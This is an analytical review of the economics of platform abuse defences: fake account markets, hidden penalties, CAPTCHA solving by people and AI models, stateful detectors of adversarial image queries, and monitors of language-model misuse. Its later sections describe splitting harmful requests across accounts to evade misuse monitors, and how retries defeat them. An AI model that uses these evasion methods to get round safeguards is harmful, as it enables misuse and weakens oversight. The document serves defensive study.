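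The later prices cover only the verification, so they don't show that finished accounts have become cheaper. Still, most of these prices are far below the $20 per account that made the hypothetical attack in the first section unprofitable. That attacker used up 250 accounts and stood to gain $1,000. Those 250 accounts would have cost $10 on Twitter at the median price, or up to $375 on Facebook with phone verification. The 999 accounts that shorten a 20-day search to two days would have cost about $40 on Twitter.

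Internet addresses are also cheap, though Facebook was right that they cost more than rewording a message. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues give a price of $250 a month for 15,000 to 30,000 proxy addresses, or about one or two cents each. On a single day, the best-supplied Twitter merchant had an estimated 22,000 addresses to register accounts from.

Platforms can raise these prices. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost 56% more than those without. Phone verification raises prices further, but only while phone numbers are hard to get. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) found that the price of phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30% to 40% as merchants exploited free internet phone numbers, until Google penalised the carriers that merchants abused most.

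The Cambridge figures vary just as much by country. A verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. A high price in one country protects a platform less if accounts from other countries can operate there. The researchers also tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts. They succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. The difference was largely because platforms can recognise many of the virtual numbers that cheaper vendors use. If a vendor charges for failures, a 21% success rate means paying for almost five attempts per verified account.

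Mass suspensions work for a while. At the end of their study, Thomas and colleagues helped Twitter disable an estimated 95% of the accounts that the 27 merchants had registered, including unsold stock. Of the accounts they bought immediately afterwards, 90% did not work when delivered. At the median price, and without replacements from the merchant, that raises the cost of a working account from 4 cents to 40. Two weeks later, 54% did not work when delivered, which lowers the cost to about 9 cents.

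### Who notices a hidden response

An attacker who suspects that Facebook is hiding their messages can check from another account. *An end to shadow banning?* (Leerssen, 2023), a legal study of secret penalties on platforms, argues that hiding someone's posts completely is unlikely to fool them for long. All likes and replies stop, and the user can log out, switch accounts or ask a friend to look. Accounts cost only a few cents each, so an attacker can easily use a second one to see whether their messages are hidden, which restores one-bit feedback. A phisher can also count the stolen passwords coming in. Stein and colleagues expected attackers to notice eventually, and claimed only that hiding delays this.

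Partial measures, such as showing a post to fewer people or ranking it lower, are harder to detect because the user who posted it can't easily distinguish them from the effects of a dull post or a busy day. Researchers have detected such penalties by using bots or volunteers to collect rankings on a large scale. Most users can't do that, but a business that runs thousands of accounts might be able to, so a subtle penalty can be easier to detect for the attacker it was meant for than for an honest user.

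Users can't appeal a penalty they don't know about. Leerssen considers this worse than a penalty without an explanation, which a user can at least complain about. YouTube, for example, used to stop some videos from earning advertising money without telling their creators which ones. When it began to disclose this in 2018, many creators protested that its decisions were inconsistent and discriminatory. The disclosure caused YouTube more trouble, but it also exposed decisions that needed review.

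Hiding a response also deprives the operator of information about its own mistakes. After its mass suspension, Twitter received requests to restore only 0.08% of the suspended accounts, and it judged that 93% of those requests came from fraudulent accounts. Thomas and colleagues concluded that more than 99.99% of the suspensions were correct. This optimistically assumes that nearly every wrongly suspended user appealed. If the suspensions had been hidden, however, there would have been no appeals to count. DeKoven and colleagues received only a handful of complaints from legitimate Instagram users, but some people whose follows were removed a day later may not have noticed.

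There is less reason to hide a response from someone who broke a rule by accident. Facebook's engineers recognised this in 2011, when they reported that explaining the rules to real users who sent friend requests to strangers had greatly improved those users' behaviour. Later research on offensive comments points the same way. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* and found that automatic deletion reduced later rule-breaking in threads of 20 comments or fewer. Hiding comments had only small effects, which could have been due to chance.

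Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, point out that Facebook notified authors when it deleted their comments. That may explain the difference, although deletion and hiding differ in other ways. Their two randomised trials, each with 100,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, tested silent filtering. The stronger filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, yet neither trial found any change in how much people visited, read or posted. But Nextdoor randomised which users saw less offensive content, not whose posts it hid, so the trials provide little evidence of what authors would do if they were told their posts had been hidden.

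### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act now restricts secret penalties. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a platform to give users its reasons when it removes or demotes their content or suspends their account. It must do so by the date the restriction begins, if it has the user's contact details. Leerssen concludes that the law in effect bans secret penalties, with limited exceptions.

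The main exception is for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". A bulk spam campaign clearly falls under it. Phishing is deceptive and often high-volume, but whether it is commercial seems open to argument, and a handful of carefully targeted messages would not be high-volume. The platform also judges for itself when the exception applies. An honest user whom a classifier mistakes for a bulk spammer has a right to notice, but the platform will believe it owes none, so the user may never find out.

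The law leaves more room for delay. Article 17 ties the notice to the start of the restriction and doesn't require a platform to act as soon as it detects something. A platform that waited a day before removing a post and telling its author why would seem to comply. Hiding the author's posts without telling them would not comply unless the exception applied. The delayed notice would give an attacker the same feedback as a visible block, but a day later, and the post would stay up in the meantime. That might be acceptable for fake followers, but a phishing message can do its damage within hours.

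## The price of an attempt at a CAPTCHA

Fake accounts usually start at a sign-up form, and many sites put a CAPTCHA there. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a computer can generate and mark, and that people should solve easily but programs should fail. The name dates from 2000 and stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. For years the usual puzzle was a line of distorted letters to type out. Later puzzles asked users to pick the photos that showed a bus or a traffic light.

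By that definition, a CAPTCHA fails as soon as a program can solve it. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, judged it by price instead. Attackers could already pay people to solve the puzzles, so a CAPTCHA couldn't keep them out altogether, but it could still make an account cost more than the attacker would earn from it. In their example, a spam message advertising drugs earns about $0.00001. If a solution costs a tenth of a cent, the spammer must send 100 messages from a new account to recover the cost of opening it, and loses money if the provider closes the account before then.

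A site can therefore use the puzzle as a cheap first check and reserve expensive checks for visitors who look likely to pass the break-even point. In 2010 Google asked for a code sent by text message only after a warning sign, such as several sign-ups from one internet address. Gmail accounts had typically sold for $8 per thousand, but Motoyama and colleagues heard that they became hard to buy at any price. As solutions get cheaper, though, the break-even point falls, and the site has to use the expensive check earlier and on more people.

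### Buying and selling solutions

The team studied the market from both sides. As customers, they spent about five months sending puzzles to eight solving services, one every five minutes. The puzzles came from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, a service that supplies puzzles to many sites. As workers, they joined two sites that recruited solvers and recorded about 54,000 puzzles in 82 days. To avoid doing the attackers' work, they paid the same services to solve each puzzle they received. They also interviewed the owner of a solving service, whom they call Mr. E.

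In 2007, advertisements offered workers as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved. The typical offer fell to $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and about $0.75 in 2010, when some workers earned $0.50. Recruiters had moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Customers commonly paid $1 to $2 per thousand, though the most expensive service charged $20. Mr. E said half of his revenue was profit.

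All but one of the services got 86% to 89% of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. They could also learn to solve new kinds of puzzles. In December 2009 Microsoft introduced one that asked users to tell cats from dogs. About five weeks later, a service was selling solutions to it for $4 per thousand, twice the service's normal price. The service got 46.5% of them right, and customers did not have to pay for wrong answers.

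### Why software lost to cheap labour

A program can attempt a puzzle for almost nothing, so it might seem bound to undercut people. But someone has to write the program first. The number of attempts it must make before it beats human labour is:

break-even attempts = development cost / (price of a human solution × accuracy)

Motoyama and colleagues assumed that a solving program would cost $10,000 to develop and would be right 30% of the time, the accuracy a real program achieved on reCAPTCHA's puzzles from early 2008. At $0.50 per thousand, $10,000 buys 20 million human solutions, and the program needs about 67 million attempts to produce as many correct answers. The $0.50 is a worker's wage, so it is the right comparison for a solving service deciding whether to replace its staff. A customer who would otherwise pay $2 per thousand breaks even after about 17 million attempts.

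Sites changed their puzzles sooner than that. When news of the reCAPTCHA program came out in mid-December 2009, it could still solve 18% of the puzzles in use. Less than six weeks later, reCAPTCHA was using different puzzles, and nobody updated the program. At its faster setting, the program took 12 seconds per attempt, so one laptop would have needed 25 years to make 67 million attempts. Mr. E had also tried software and called it "a big waste of time."

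Low accuracy also made the software easier to block. Many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven failures. With a limit of five, a program that is right 30% of the time gets an average of about two solutions from each address, while workers who are right 87% of the time get about 33. If a new address costs one cent, replacing blocked addresses adds 30 cents to the cost of a thousand solutions from the workers and almost $5 to the cost of a thousand from the program, nearly ten times the wages the program was meant to save. The added cost would be lower if the blocks expired quickly.

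A site could also watch its overall success rate, a form of batch-level monitoring. One wrong answer is weak evidence of a program, because people mistype too. Suppose people pass 90% of the time, and a program that passes 30% of the time starts making a tenth of all attempts. The site's overall rate drops to 84%, and if it stays there for days, the operator can tell that something has changed. Some well-run sites kept replacement puzzles ready for this. A program that made only 1% of the attempts would lower the rate to 89.4% and might escape notice, but it would also take much longer to earn back its cost.

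Motoyama and colleagues argued that CAPTCHAs reverse the roles in spam filtering, where the attacker writes new messages and the defender has to recognise them. With a CAPTCHA, the attacker has to recognise each new puzzle the site generates, which is almost always the harder job. They concluded that against software "the conscientious defender has largely won the war". The argument depends on each new puzzle requiring a new program, and it doesn't apply to human solvers, who need no reprogramming.

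### What AI did to the price

More than a decade later, attackers were still paying people to solve CAPTCHAs. In *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues posed as workers at two solving services for 92 days and recorded 425,257 attacks on 1,417 sites. This count covers only requests that reached the team's simulated workers, so the services' full traffic was probably larger. About 60% of the recorded attacks targeted Twitter, mostly to create fake accounts. Other customers wanted concert tickets, visa appointments or payouts from lawsuits. The solving services the team found charged $1 to $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs, about the same as in 2010.

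AI models that handle both images and text can read a puzzle's instructions and attempt it without a specially written program. That removes the $10,000 from the break-even calculation, along with the main penalty for attackers when a site changes its puzzles. At first, however, an attempt by a model cost more than an attempt by a person. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) reports a cost of $0.024 per challenge for Halligan, a 2025 solver built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that passed 61% of the time across 26 types of puzzle. That is $24 per thousand, at least six times what the human services charged.

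*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial and open models on 378 puzzles of 18 types. It called 11 types broken because the models passed them more than 40% of the time on average. It calculated most of its retry results by assuming that attempts are independent. Under that assumption, a puzzle type with a 40% pass rate on one try has a 78% chance of being solved within three, and one with a 60% rate has a 94% chance. GPT-5, the strongest model overall, usually needed one or two attempts on the broken types, and each success cost less than 10 cents.

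Wang and colleagues describe this cost as similar to that of human solvers, which they put at 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle. The services in the C-FRAME study charged only 0.1 to 0.4 cents, so a success that cost the full 10 cents would be at least 25 times as expensive. An attacker running a large campaign with no deadline would still have hired people.

In September 2026 Sivakorn and Gottlieb passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions using free models on an ordinary laptop, paying only for a little electricity. The models were much less accurate on individual puzzles, picking exactly the right squares in 58% of puzzles made of nine separate photos and 43.5% of puzzles that cut one photo into 16 squares.

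Part of the difference comes from the retry budget. reCAPTCHA often served another puzzle instead of ending the session, and the program could attempt up to 20. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also think reCAPTCHA accepts some slightly imperfect answers. The median successful session took three puzzles and 57 seconds. A cap of three puzzles would therefore have stopped at most half of the successes, and an attacker could then have opened another session.

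They also gave plain-language instructions to an AI assistant, Claude Sonnet 5, to see whether someone who couldn't code could do the same. It was more accurate, but it took an average of 38 seconds on the nine-photo puzzles and 84 seconds on the 16-square ones. A reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes without a submission, and every failure in their small live trial was a timeout.

| Solver | Cost per thousand | Success rate |
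|---|---|---|
| Human services, 2010 | $1–20 | 86–89% of answers at most services |
| Human services in the C-FRAME study | $1–4 | not given |
| Halligan, 2025 | $24 | 61% of puzzles |
| GPT-5 on COGNITION's broken types | under $100 per thousand successes | mostly over 40% on one try |
| Claude Sonnet 5, nine photos, 2026 | $150 | 95.5% of puzzles |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 16 squares, 2026 | $268 | 50.5% of puzzles |
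| Free local models, 2026 | no fee | 92.6% of sessions |

Better accuracy also weakens the old ways of detecting solving software. A solver that passes about as often as people do uses up few addresses and barely changes a site's overall success rate. In 2010 the warning sign was a fall in the success rate, but Wang and colleagues now advise operators to look for a sudden rise, or for solving times that become too similar.

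### Puzzles that AI still failed

Six of the types in COGNITION held up better, with average pass rates below 20%. They asked the solver to:

- click icons in a given order
- place a dot at the end of a path
- pick the largest area in a drawing
- add up the numbers on dice
- select the parts of a picture that contain an object
- match a rotation

Models often described the right answer but then clicked in the wrong place or miscounted. For GPT-5, a success on these CAPTCHA types cost ten to a hundred or more times as much as one on the broken types.

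These averages cover seven models, but an attacker needs only the best one. GPT-5 passed 30% of the puzzles about selecting parts of a picture, which would give it a 66% chance of passing within three independent tries. Wang and colleagues made another puzzle harder by asking solvers to click on an animal's visible eyes. GPT-5's pass rate fell from over 95% to zero, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still passed 23.3% of the time, which would give it about a 55% chance within three tries. The samples were also small, with about 20 puzzles per type, so a model that could solve one in ten would score zero about 12% of the time.

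Remembering earlier failures didn't clearly help. In one test, GPT-5 kept a record of its attempts within a session and learned only whether each had passed. Across the six types and three similar ones, it succeeded within three tries 24.4% of the time, compared with a predicted 21.0% without memory. With only five runs per type, a single lucky run could move a type's score by 20 percentage points. One-bit feedback also helps little here, because the solver can't learn from it which click missed or which die it misread.

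Later models did better on at least one of the six. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight AI agents on ten types of puzzle. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90%. It passed 55.5% of puzzles that involved clicking icons in order, while GPT-5 had passed 10% of a similar type in COGNITION. At a 55.5% pass rate, at least one of three independent tries would succeed 91% of the time.

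The September results also bear on the COGNITION type that asks for the parts of a picture containing an object, since reCAPTCHA's 16-square puzzles resemble it. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's free models passed 88% of the 43 sessions that contained only 16-square puzzles. Their study did not cover the dice, dot, area or rotation puzzles.

*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026), another September study of reCAPTCHA, doesn't either, but it does test whether changing the pictures still helps. Its solver combines a larger general model with a small, fast image recogniser that is trained on the larger model's answers. The solver passed all 100 of its live sessions, with a median time of 35 seconds, and got 88% of the puzzles right at the first attempt.

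Salman and Bicakci measured the learning separately, on stored images. After training on five photos of taxis, about as many as one puzzle provides, the recogniser identified 86% of new taxi photos. Boats vary more in appearance, and it identified only 48% of new boat photos after training on all six available. Adding taxis also lowered its accuracy on familiar objects by about 7 percentage points.

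They then simulated a year in which the site altered its images every month to fool the recogniser. Some of these changes cut its accuracy on the altered images to almost zero, but retraining brought it back to an average of 60% to 64%. The changes therefore protected the site at most until the next retraining, whereas in 2010 a new puzzle could make a $10,000 program worthless. However, the simulated site never tried to fool the larger model, and it changed only the images, not the task.

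In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) designed 27 new types of CAPTCHA that involve things like depth, motion and dragging pieces into place. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, while GPT-5.2, the best of six models from around the end of 2025, solved 5.9%. The models' low scores are partly due to how the team selected the types, since they kept only those that one of the six, Gemini 3 Flash, usually failed in a pilot.

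Liu and colleagues argue that attacking these puzzles would be "financially ruinous", and the test of GPT-5.2 did cost $3,122. But Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% for a total of $6.50, or less than 50 cents per success. That is still more than a hundred times the price of a human solution, so an attacker would do better to hire people. The new puzzles are designed to be easy for people, who solved them in an average of 31 seconds. That is about twice as long as the 2010 services needed, so the price might double to between $2 and $8 per thousand solutions.

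### What honest users pay

An honest user spends 31 seconds on a CAPTCHA, which is worth about 13 cents at $15 an hour. An attacker can buy a solution for 0.1 to 0.4 cents, so the puzzle costs the honest user at least 30 times as much. Proof of work for email had a similar flaw, though there the attacker's advantage came from hijacked computers rather than cheap labour. A worker who takes 10 to 13 seconds per puzzle needs about three hours to solve a thousand, so the 2010 wages work out to roughly 15 to 25 cents an hour.

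Some honest users also fail. Even the paid solvers of 2010 usually got more than one answer in ten wrong. When Motoyama and colleagues looked at 1,025 puzzles, they could not solve 16, seven of which were unreadable. A limit on failures can therefore block honest users. If everyone in a school shares one internet address and fails 13% of the time, a forum that blocks the address after five failures would lock out the whole school after about 38 attempts.

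Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may place a heavier burden on people with disabilities. Making the puzzles harder for AI can increase that burden. Someone with poor eyesight may not be able to judge depth in a picture, and someone with a tremor may struggle to drag a piece into place. A 98.8% success rate in a small trial gives little idea of how well such users would do.

### Background scores and attestation

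Many sites now try to avoid showing puzzles, which spares most honest users from solving one. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, from 2018, scores a visitor's behavior from 0 (probably a program) to 1 (probably a person). Google sends the score directly to the site, so attackers see only what the site does next and get less feedback. Cloudflare's Turnstile, from 2022, also works without puzzles.

Checking a solver's behaviour can catch AI agents even when their answers are right. Song and colleagues reran eight of their puzzle types and accepted an answer only if the agent's clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 24%, and the best agent averaged 45%. These agents had not been trained to pass the extra check, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

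Attackers can get around background scores in two ways. The first is to solve the picture puzzle that many sites fall back on when the score is too low or uncertain. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used new browsers with no history and no Google account, which reCAPTCHA consistently sent to the puzzles, and their free models passed anyway. Honest people who clear their browsing data or stay signed out for privacy are also more likely to get puzzles. The second is to pay people to pass the check. Nguyen and colleagues found that solving services also handle checks without puzzles, where the score is meant to accept a real person's behaviour.

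Attestation replaces the test with a guarantee from someone the site trusts. In device attestation, the maker of a phone or computer confirms that a request comes from a genuine device. Apple's version, Private Access Tokens, has been available since 2022 and does not tell the site who owns the device. An attacker then has to pay for hardware, but the added cost per attempt depends on how many confirmations each device can get. Suppose a used phone costs $100 and lasts a year. With a limit of 100 confirmations a day, a thousand confirmations would cost $2.74, about the same as paying people to solve a thousand CAPTCHAs. A limit of 10 a day would raise that to $27, but it could also block an honest person who visits many sites.

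Device attestation does not show that a person is using the device, since a program can operate a genuine phone. It can also exclude people with old devices or unusual browsers. In 2023, Google proposed a similar system for the web, Web Environment Integrity, but dropped it that year after critics objected that sites could use it to block browsers they did not approve of.

With identity attestation, an organisation checks something like a passport or a face to confirm that each account belongs to a different person. People must trust that organisation with sensitive information, and the system excludes those without the right documents. Attackers could probably rent identities from the kind of people who now solve puzzles for them. But while a full-time worker can solve more than 10,000 puzzles a week, they have only one identity to rent out, and a site can ban it after the first abuse.

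## Linking queries to image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "dog" or "adult content". Companies including Google and Clarifai sell access to classifiers online, and social networks use them to block forbidden pictures. An attacker may want to alter a picture so slightly that people see no real difference but the classifier mislabels it. Researchers call the result an adversarial example.

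Many services return only a label, so the attacker learns only whether an altered picture got through. Researchers found that this is enough to guide a search. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the first attack of this kind needed over 100,000 queries to reliably find a small enough change, and later attacks cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In their tests on a standard classifier, the median ranged from 328 to 9,731 queries, depending on the attack and how they measured the change.

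In these searches, attackers send many nearly identical pictures, which honest users rarely do. A service that stores past queries can therefore look for this pattern without recognising any single picture as malicious. Researchers call such defences stateful.

### A history for each account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a temporary history of each account's queries. A neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers, giving similar numbers to pictures that look alike, and the service stores these instead of the picture. When a new query arrives, the service finds the 50 most similar queries in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service flags the query, closes the account and clears its history. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to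 flag 0.1% of a random stream of ordinary pictures.

Chen and colleagues tested two existing attacks on a classifier for images 32 pixels square. Both attacks always succeeded, but one triggered an average of 288 flags per adversarial example and the other 6,377. That is about one flag every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries. The most effective attack they designed against their own defence succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 flags. At the median 2013 price of a Twitter account, 97 replacement accounts would cost less than $4, but at $20 each they would cost $1,940.

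An attacker could instead keep one account and wait for old queries to expire. If the service stored queries for 100 hours, avoiding 97 flags this way would take more than a year. The stored history would take up only 5.5 gigabytes and cost the service 14 cents a month, even for a customer who constantly sent the 1,800 queries a minute that Google then allowed.

The false positive rate is a bigger problem than storage. If the service wrongly flags 0.1% of honest queries and closes an account at the first flag, an honest customer loses the account after 1,000 queries on average. A customer sending queries at Google's maximum rate would reach that number in about half a minute. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a real service might need a lower false positive rate.

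### One history for everyone

An attacker who switches accounts also starts with an empty query history. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the 2019 detector rejected only six of an attack's 328 queries. Combining all users' histories would close this gap, but checking a query against a million stored pictures with the 2019 method would take about 240 times as long as classifying it.

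Blacklight, built by Li and colleagues, makes the comparison much faster. It first adds a secret pattern to the picture and rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes most tiny changes. It then divides the picture into thousands of overlapping strips and turns each one into a number with a one-way hash, a function that is impractical to reverse. Blacklight stores 50 of these numbers as the picture's fingerprint. Two nearly identical pictures share most of their strips, so their fingerprints mostly match. If more than 25 of the 50 numbers match those of any earlier picture, Blacklight rejects the query, whichever account it came from. It does not ban anyone, so an honest user who triggers a false positive has one picture rejected but can keep using the system.

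An earlier version of the paper, *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), estimated that a million fingerprints take up about two gigabytes. At that rate, the roughly 300 million images that Facebook's moderation systems handled each day would need about 600 gigabytes. The operator would reset the system by clearing the stored fingerprints every day or two. In the 2020 tests, an attacker who paused after each rejection until the next reset needed an average of 1,092 resets with the fastest attack, or about three years with daily resets.

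The 2022 tests covered eight attacks on four classifiers, with up to 100,000 queries per attempt. Blacklight detected every attempt, after fewer than ten queries on average for seven of the attacks and between 18 and 42 for the eighth. It rejected at least 96% of the queries from those seven attacks and 64% to 95% of those from the eighth, and no attempt succeeded. However, some of the attacks were weak even without Blacklight, and one succeeded only 1% of the time on one of the undefended classifiers.

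Li and colleagues measured false positive rates below 0.1% for Blacklight on standard test images. They also tested it on 80,000 Flickr photos for each of 20 subjects and, after removing duplicates, found rates from 0.03% for flies to 1.01% for snails. At 300 million images a day, a rate of 0.1% means 300,000 wrong rejections. If one attacker also sent 10,000 queries that day and Blacklight rejected them all, about 97% of the rejected images would still come from honest users, which is a good reason not to ban users automatically.

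*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that both the 2019 detector and Blacklight may flag a series of stills from a security camera. An honest customer who monitors a car park could have most of their queries rejected, even if the overall false positive rate stayed low.

### Detectors after 2023

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that leading stateful detectors failed against attackers who adapted to them.

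Defenders have since looked for better evidence than the similarity of two pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing a new query with earlier ones one at a time is unreliable, because honest users' pictures can be unexpectedly similar and an adaptive attacker can make queries just different enough to avoid a match. It instead examines how a query relates to the whole history. The 2026 paper on soft labels also uses changes in the classifier's scores over time. A looser threshold catches more disguised searches but also flags more honest users, a trade-off that *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses mathematically.

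Query histories also can't expose an attacker who prepares a picture using another model and sends it only once. They don't help much either if the attacker will accept any misclassified picture. Chen and colleagues' classifier was 92% accurate, so someone sending unrelated ordinary pictures would find a mistake after about 13 tries.

### Why flagged queries need their own count

The weighted count that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed gives extra weight to flagged queries, which put an account at risk:

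cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

Uploading harmless pictures takes little effort, and Facebook let users add 1,000 to an album at once. But in the existing attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, at least half of the queries were flagged.

The separate count can change which attack looks better. In an invented example, each query costs $0.001 and the service closes an account after 20 flags.

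| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged queries | 1,000 | 200 |
| Accounts used up | 50 | 10 |
| Total cost at $0.04 per account | $4.00 | $10.40 |
| Total cost at $5 per account | $252 | $60 |

Attack A uses a fifth as many total queries as attack B, but attack B costs less than a quarter as much when accounts cost $5 each. The two cost the same at 20 cents per account, so raising account prices may also change which attack a service faces.

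In practice, the attack that uses the fewest queries may not trigger the fewest flags. Debenedetti and colleagues modified an older attack to avoid flags. It triggered fewer flags than two newer attacks did, although it used more queries in total. On a commercial detector of indecent images, another modified attack needed 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original.

Avoiding flagged queries can also be too expensive. One modified attack cut flagged queries by a third to almost a half, but it multiplied harmless ones by 350 to 1,400. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that this would be worthwhile only if a flagged query cost about 1,000 times as much as a harmless one. *Rewriting the Budget* criticizes their simplified comparisons for ignoring the cost of harmless queries, which can run into the millions.

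Attack B's 9,800 harmless queries get past the classifier, but a stateful detector like Blacklight could still flag them if they closely resemble one another. Attack B would then use up more accounts than attack A.

### Prompts split across accounts

With language models, the related queries may not look alike. An attacker can split a harmful task into parts that each seem harmless, send them separately and combine the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested this kind of attack with questions that strong models refuse and weaker, unrestricted models can't answer well. Splitting the questions got attackers more help than earlier methods did. Detectors that looked at one prompt at a time had trouble detecting the attacks, but detectors that kept a history of prompts showed promise.

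In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that links prompts across accounts. The UK AI Security Institute has also called for this kind of batch-level monitoring. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and places it in a cluster with similar requests from other users. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries. If a new request is suspicious enough, or several moderately suspicious ones build up in a cluster, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the new request. Comparing requests with clusters instead of every past conversation keeps the added delay negligible for about 99% of traffic.

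Brown and colleagues mixed simulated cyberattacks into ordinary coding and web conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
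| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking helped in both settings, but both monitors did worse when attacks were rarer. With 272 attack conversations among 27,200 honest ones, a 1.47% false positive rate means interrupting about 400 honest conversations, more than the number of attack conversations. Misuse is probably much rarer on a real service.

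Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that related requests could end up in different clusters, and ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false positives. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to check several related clusters and remove duplicates. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of them under different accounts. Brown and colleagues say a determined adaptive attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

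Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful program. The accounts may belong to one attacker or to three unrelated programmers, and the service receives the same requests either way. A better language model can identify the purpose of each request, but not who will combine the answers.

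Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 harmful programming tasks, split into 365 parts, and 11,393 honest requests for the same parts. They allowed a defence to refuse at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None of the ten policies they tested, one of which was no defence, reliably stopped attacks within these limits. On unfamiliar kinds of task, at least 99% of attacks succeeded with one attempt per part, and all succeeded with two. One policy had exact information about what every request provided and combined the records of all users. It stopped every attack but also refused 22% to 25% of the honest requests for the same parts.

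An attacker who splits a task needs every part, which should favour the defender, but retries can remove most of that advantage. If a task has four parts and the service allows each request with an independent probability of 50%, the attacker gets all four 6% of the time with one try per part and 88% of the time with five. In an easier test, one detector stopped every attack when the attacker had one attempt per part, but 98.9% succeeded after one retry.

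The feedback also helps the attacker more than the defender. In simulations, an attacker who learned from one-bit feedback succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach. The defender learns much less from the same decision, because refusing a request does not reveal whether it came from an attacker or an honest user.

The two studies disagree partly because they used different honest traffic. Brown and colleagues' honest users mostly worked on unrelated things, while many of Sun and colleagues' wanted the same thing as the attacker. Sun and colleagues constructed those requests themselves, and they acknowledge that public data do not show how common such overlap is. They also gave attackers free accounts that the service could not connect. On a real service, new accounts cost money, and attackers make mistakes that link them. The same kinds of links can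 expose networks of accounts used to copy a model.

*TwinGate* (2026) is designed for traffic that the service cannot trace to accounts. It compares each request with earlier ones by apparent purpose. In its own tests, it outperformed three other methods, one of which had a false positive rate above 10%. When Sun, who also led the work on *TwinGate*, retested a version with colleagues, it blocked nothing at the setting that met their limits for honest users.

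### What linking reveals about honest users

To link queries, a service has to keep information about people who have done nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues warned that storing users' pictures for longer than necessary creates privacy risks, which is one reason they stored 256 numbers instead. Blacklight's hashes reveal even less, and the operator can delete them daily.

Linking prompts is more intrusive than linking image queries. Brown and colleagues' monitor keeps the text of suspicious conversations because a language model has to read them together. It could keep a security researcher's private work because it resembles a stranger's attack. Deleting the text sooner would protect the researcher, but it would also help an attacker who spreads requests over weeks.

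A false positive is also harder to explain when it depends on other people's prompts. The service can't show an honest user the evidence without revealing those prompts, and rewording the request may not help if the other prompts in the cluster triggered the flag.

Sun and colleagues suggest giving the defender evidence from outside the prompts, such as payment records or stronger proof of identity. This would make it harder to pose as several unrelated people but, like identity attestation, it would reduce honest users' privacy and could shut some of them out. Privacy-preserving credentials, which let people prove, for example, that they are a unique customer without revealing who they are, could limit the loss of privacy. A service could also restrict what people can do with the model's help, for example by running code only in an isolated environment. This would not require identifying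 them, but it would limit honest programmers too.

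## Copying language models through their public interface

A company that wants to copy a language model is after the model's answers, and it can get most of them by asking ordinary questions. The attackers in the earlier cases wanted to get something past a safeguard, such as a spam message or an altered picture.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distilling somebody else's model without permission is disputed. It is not illegal in itself, according to the Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict it in their terms of use.

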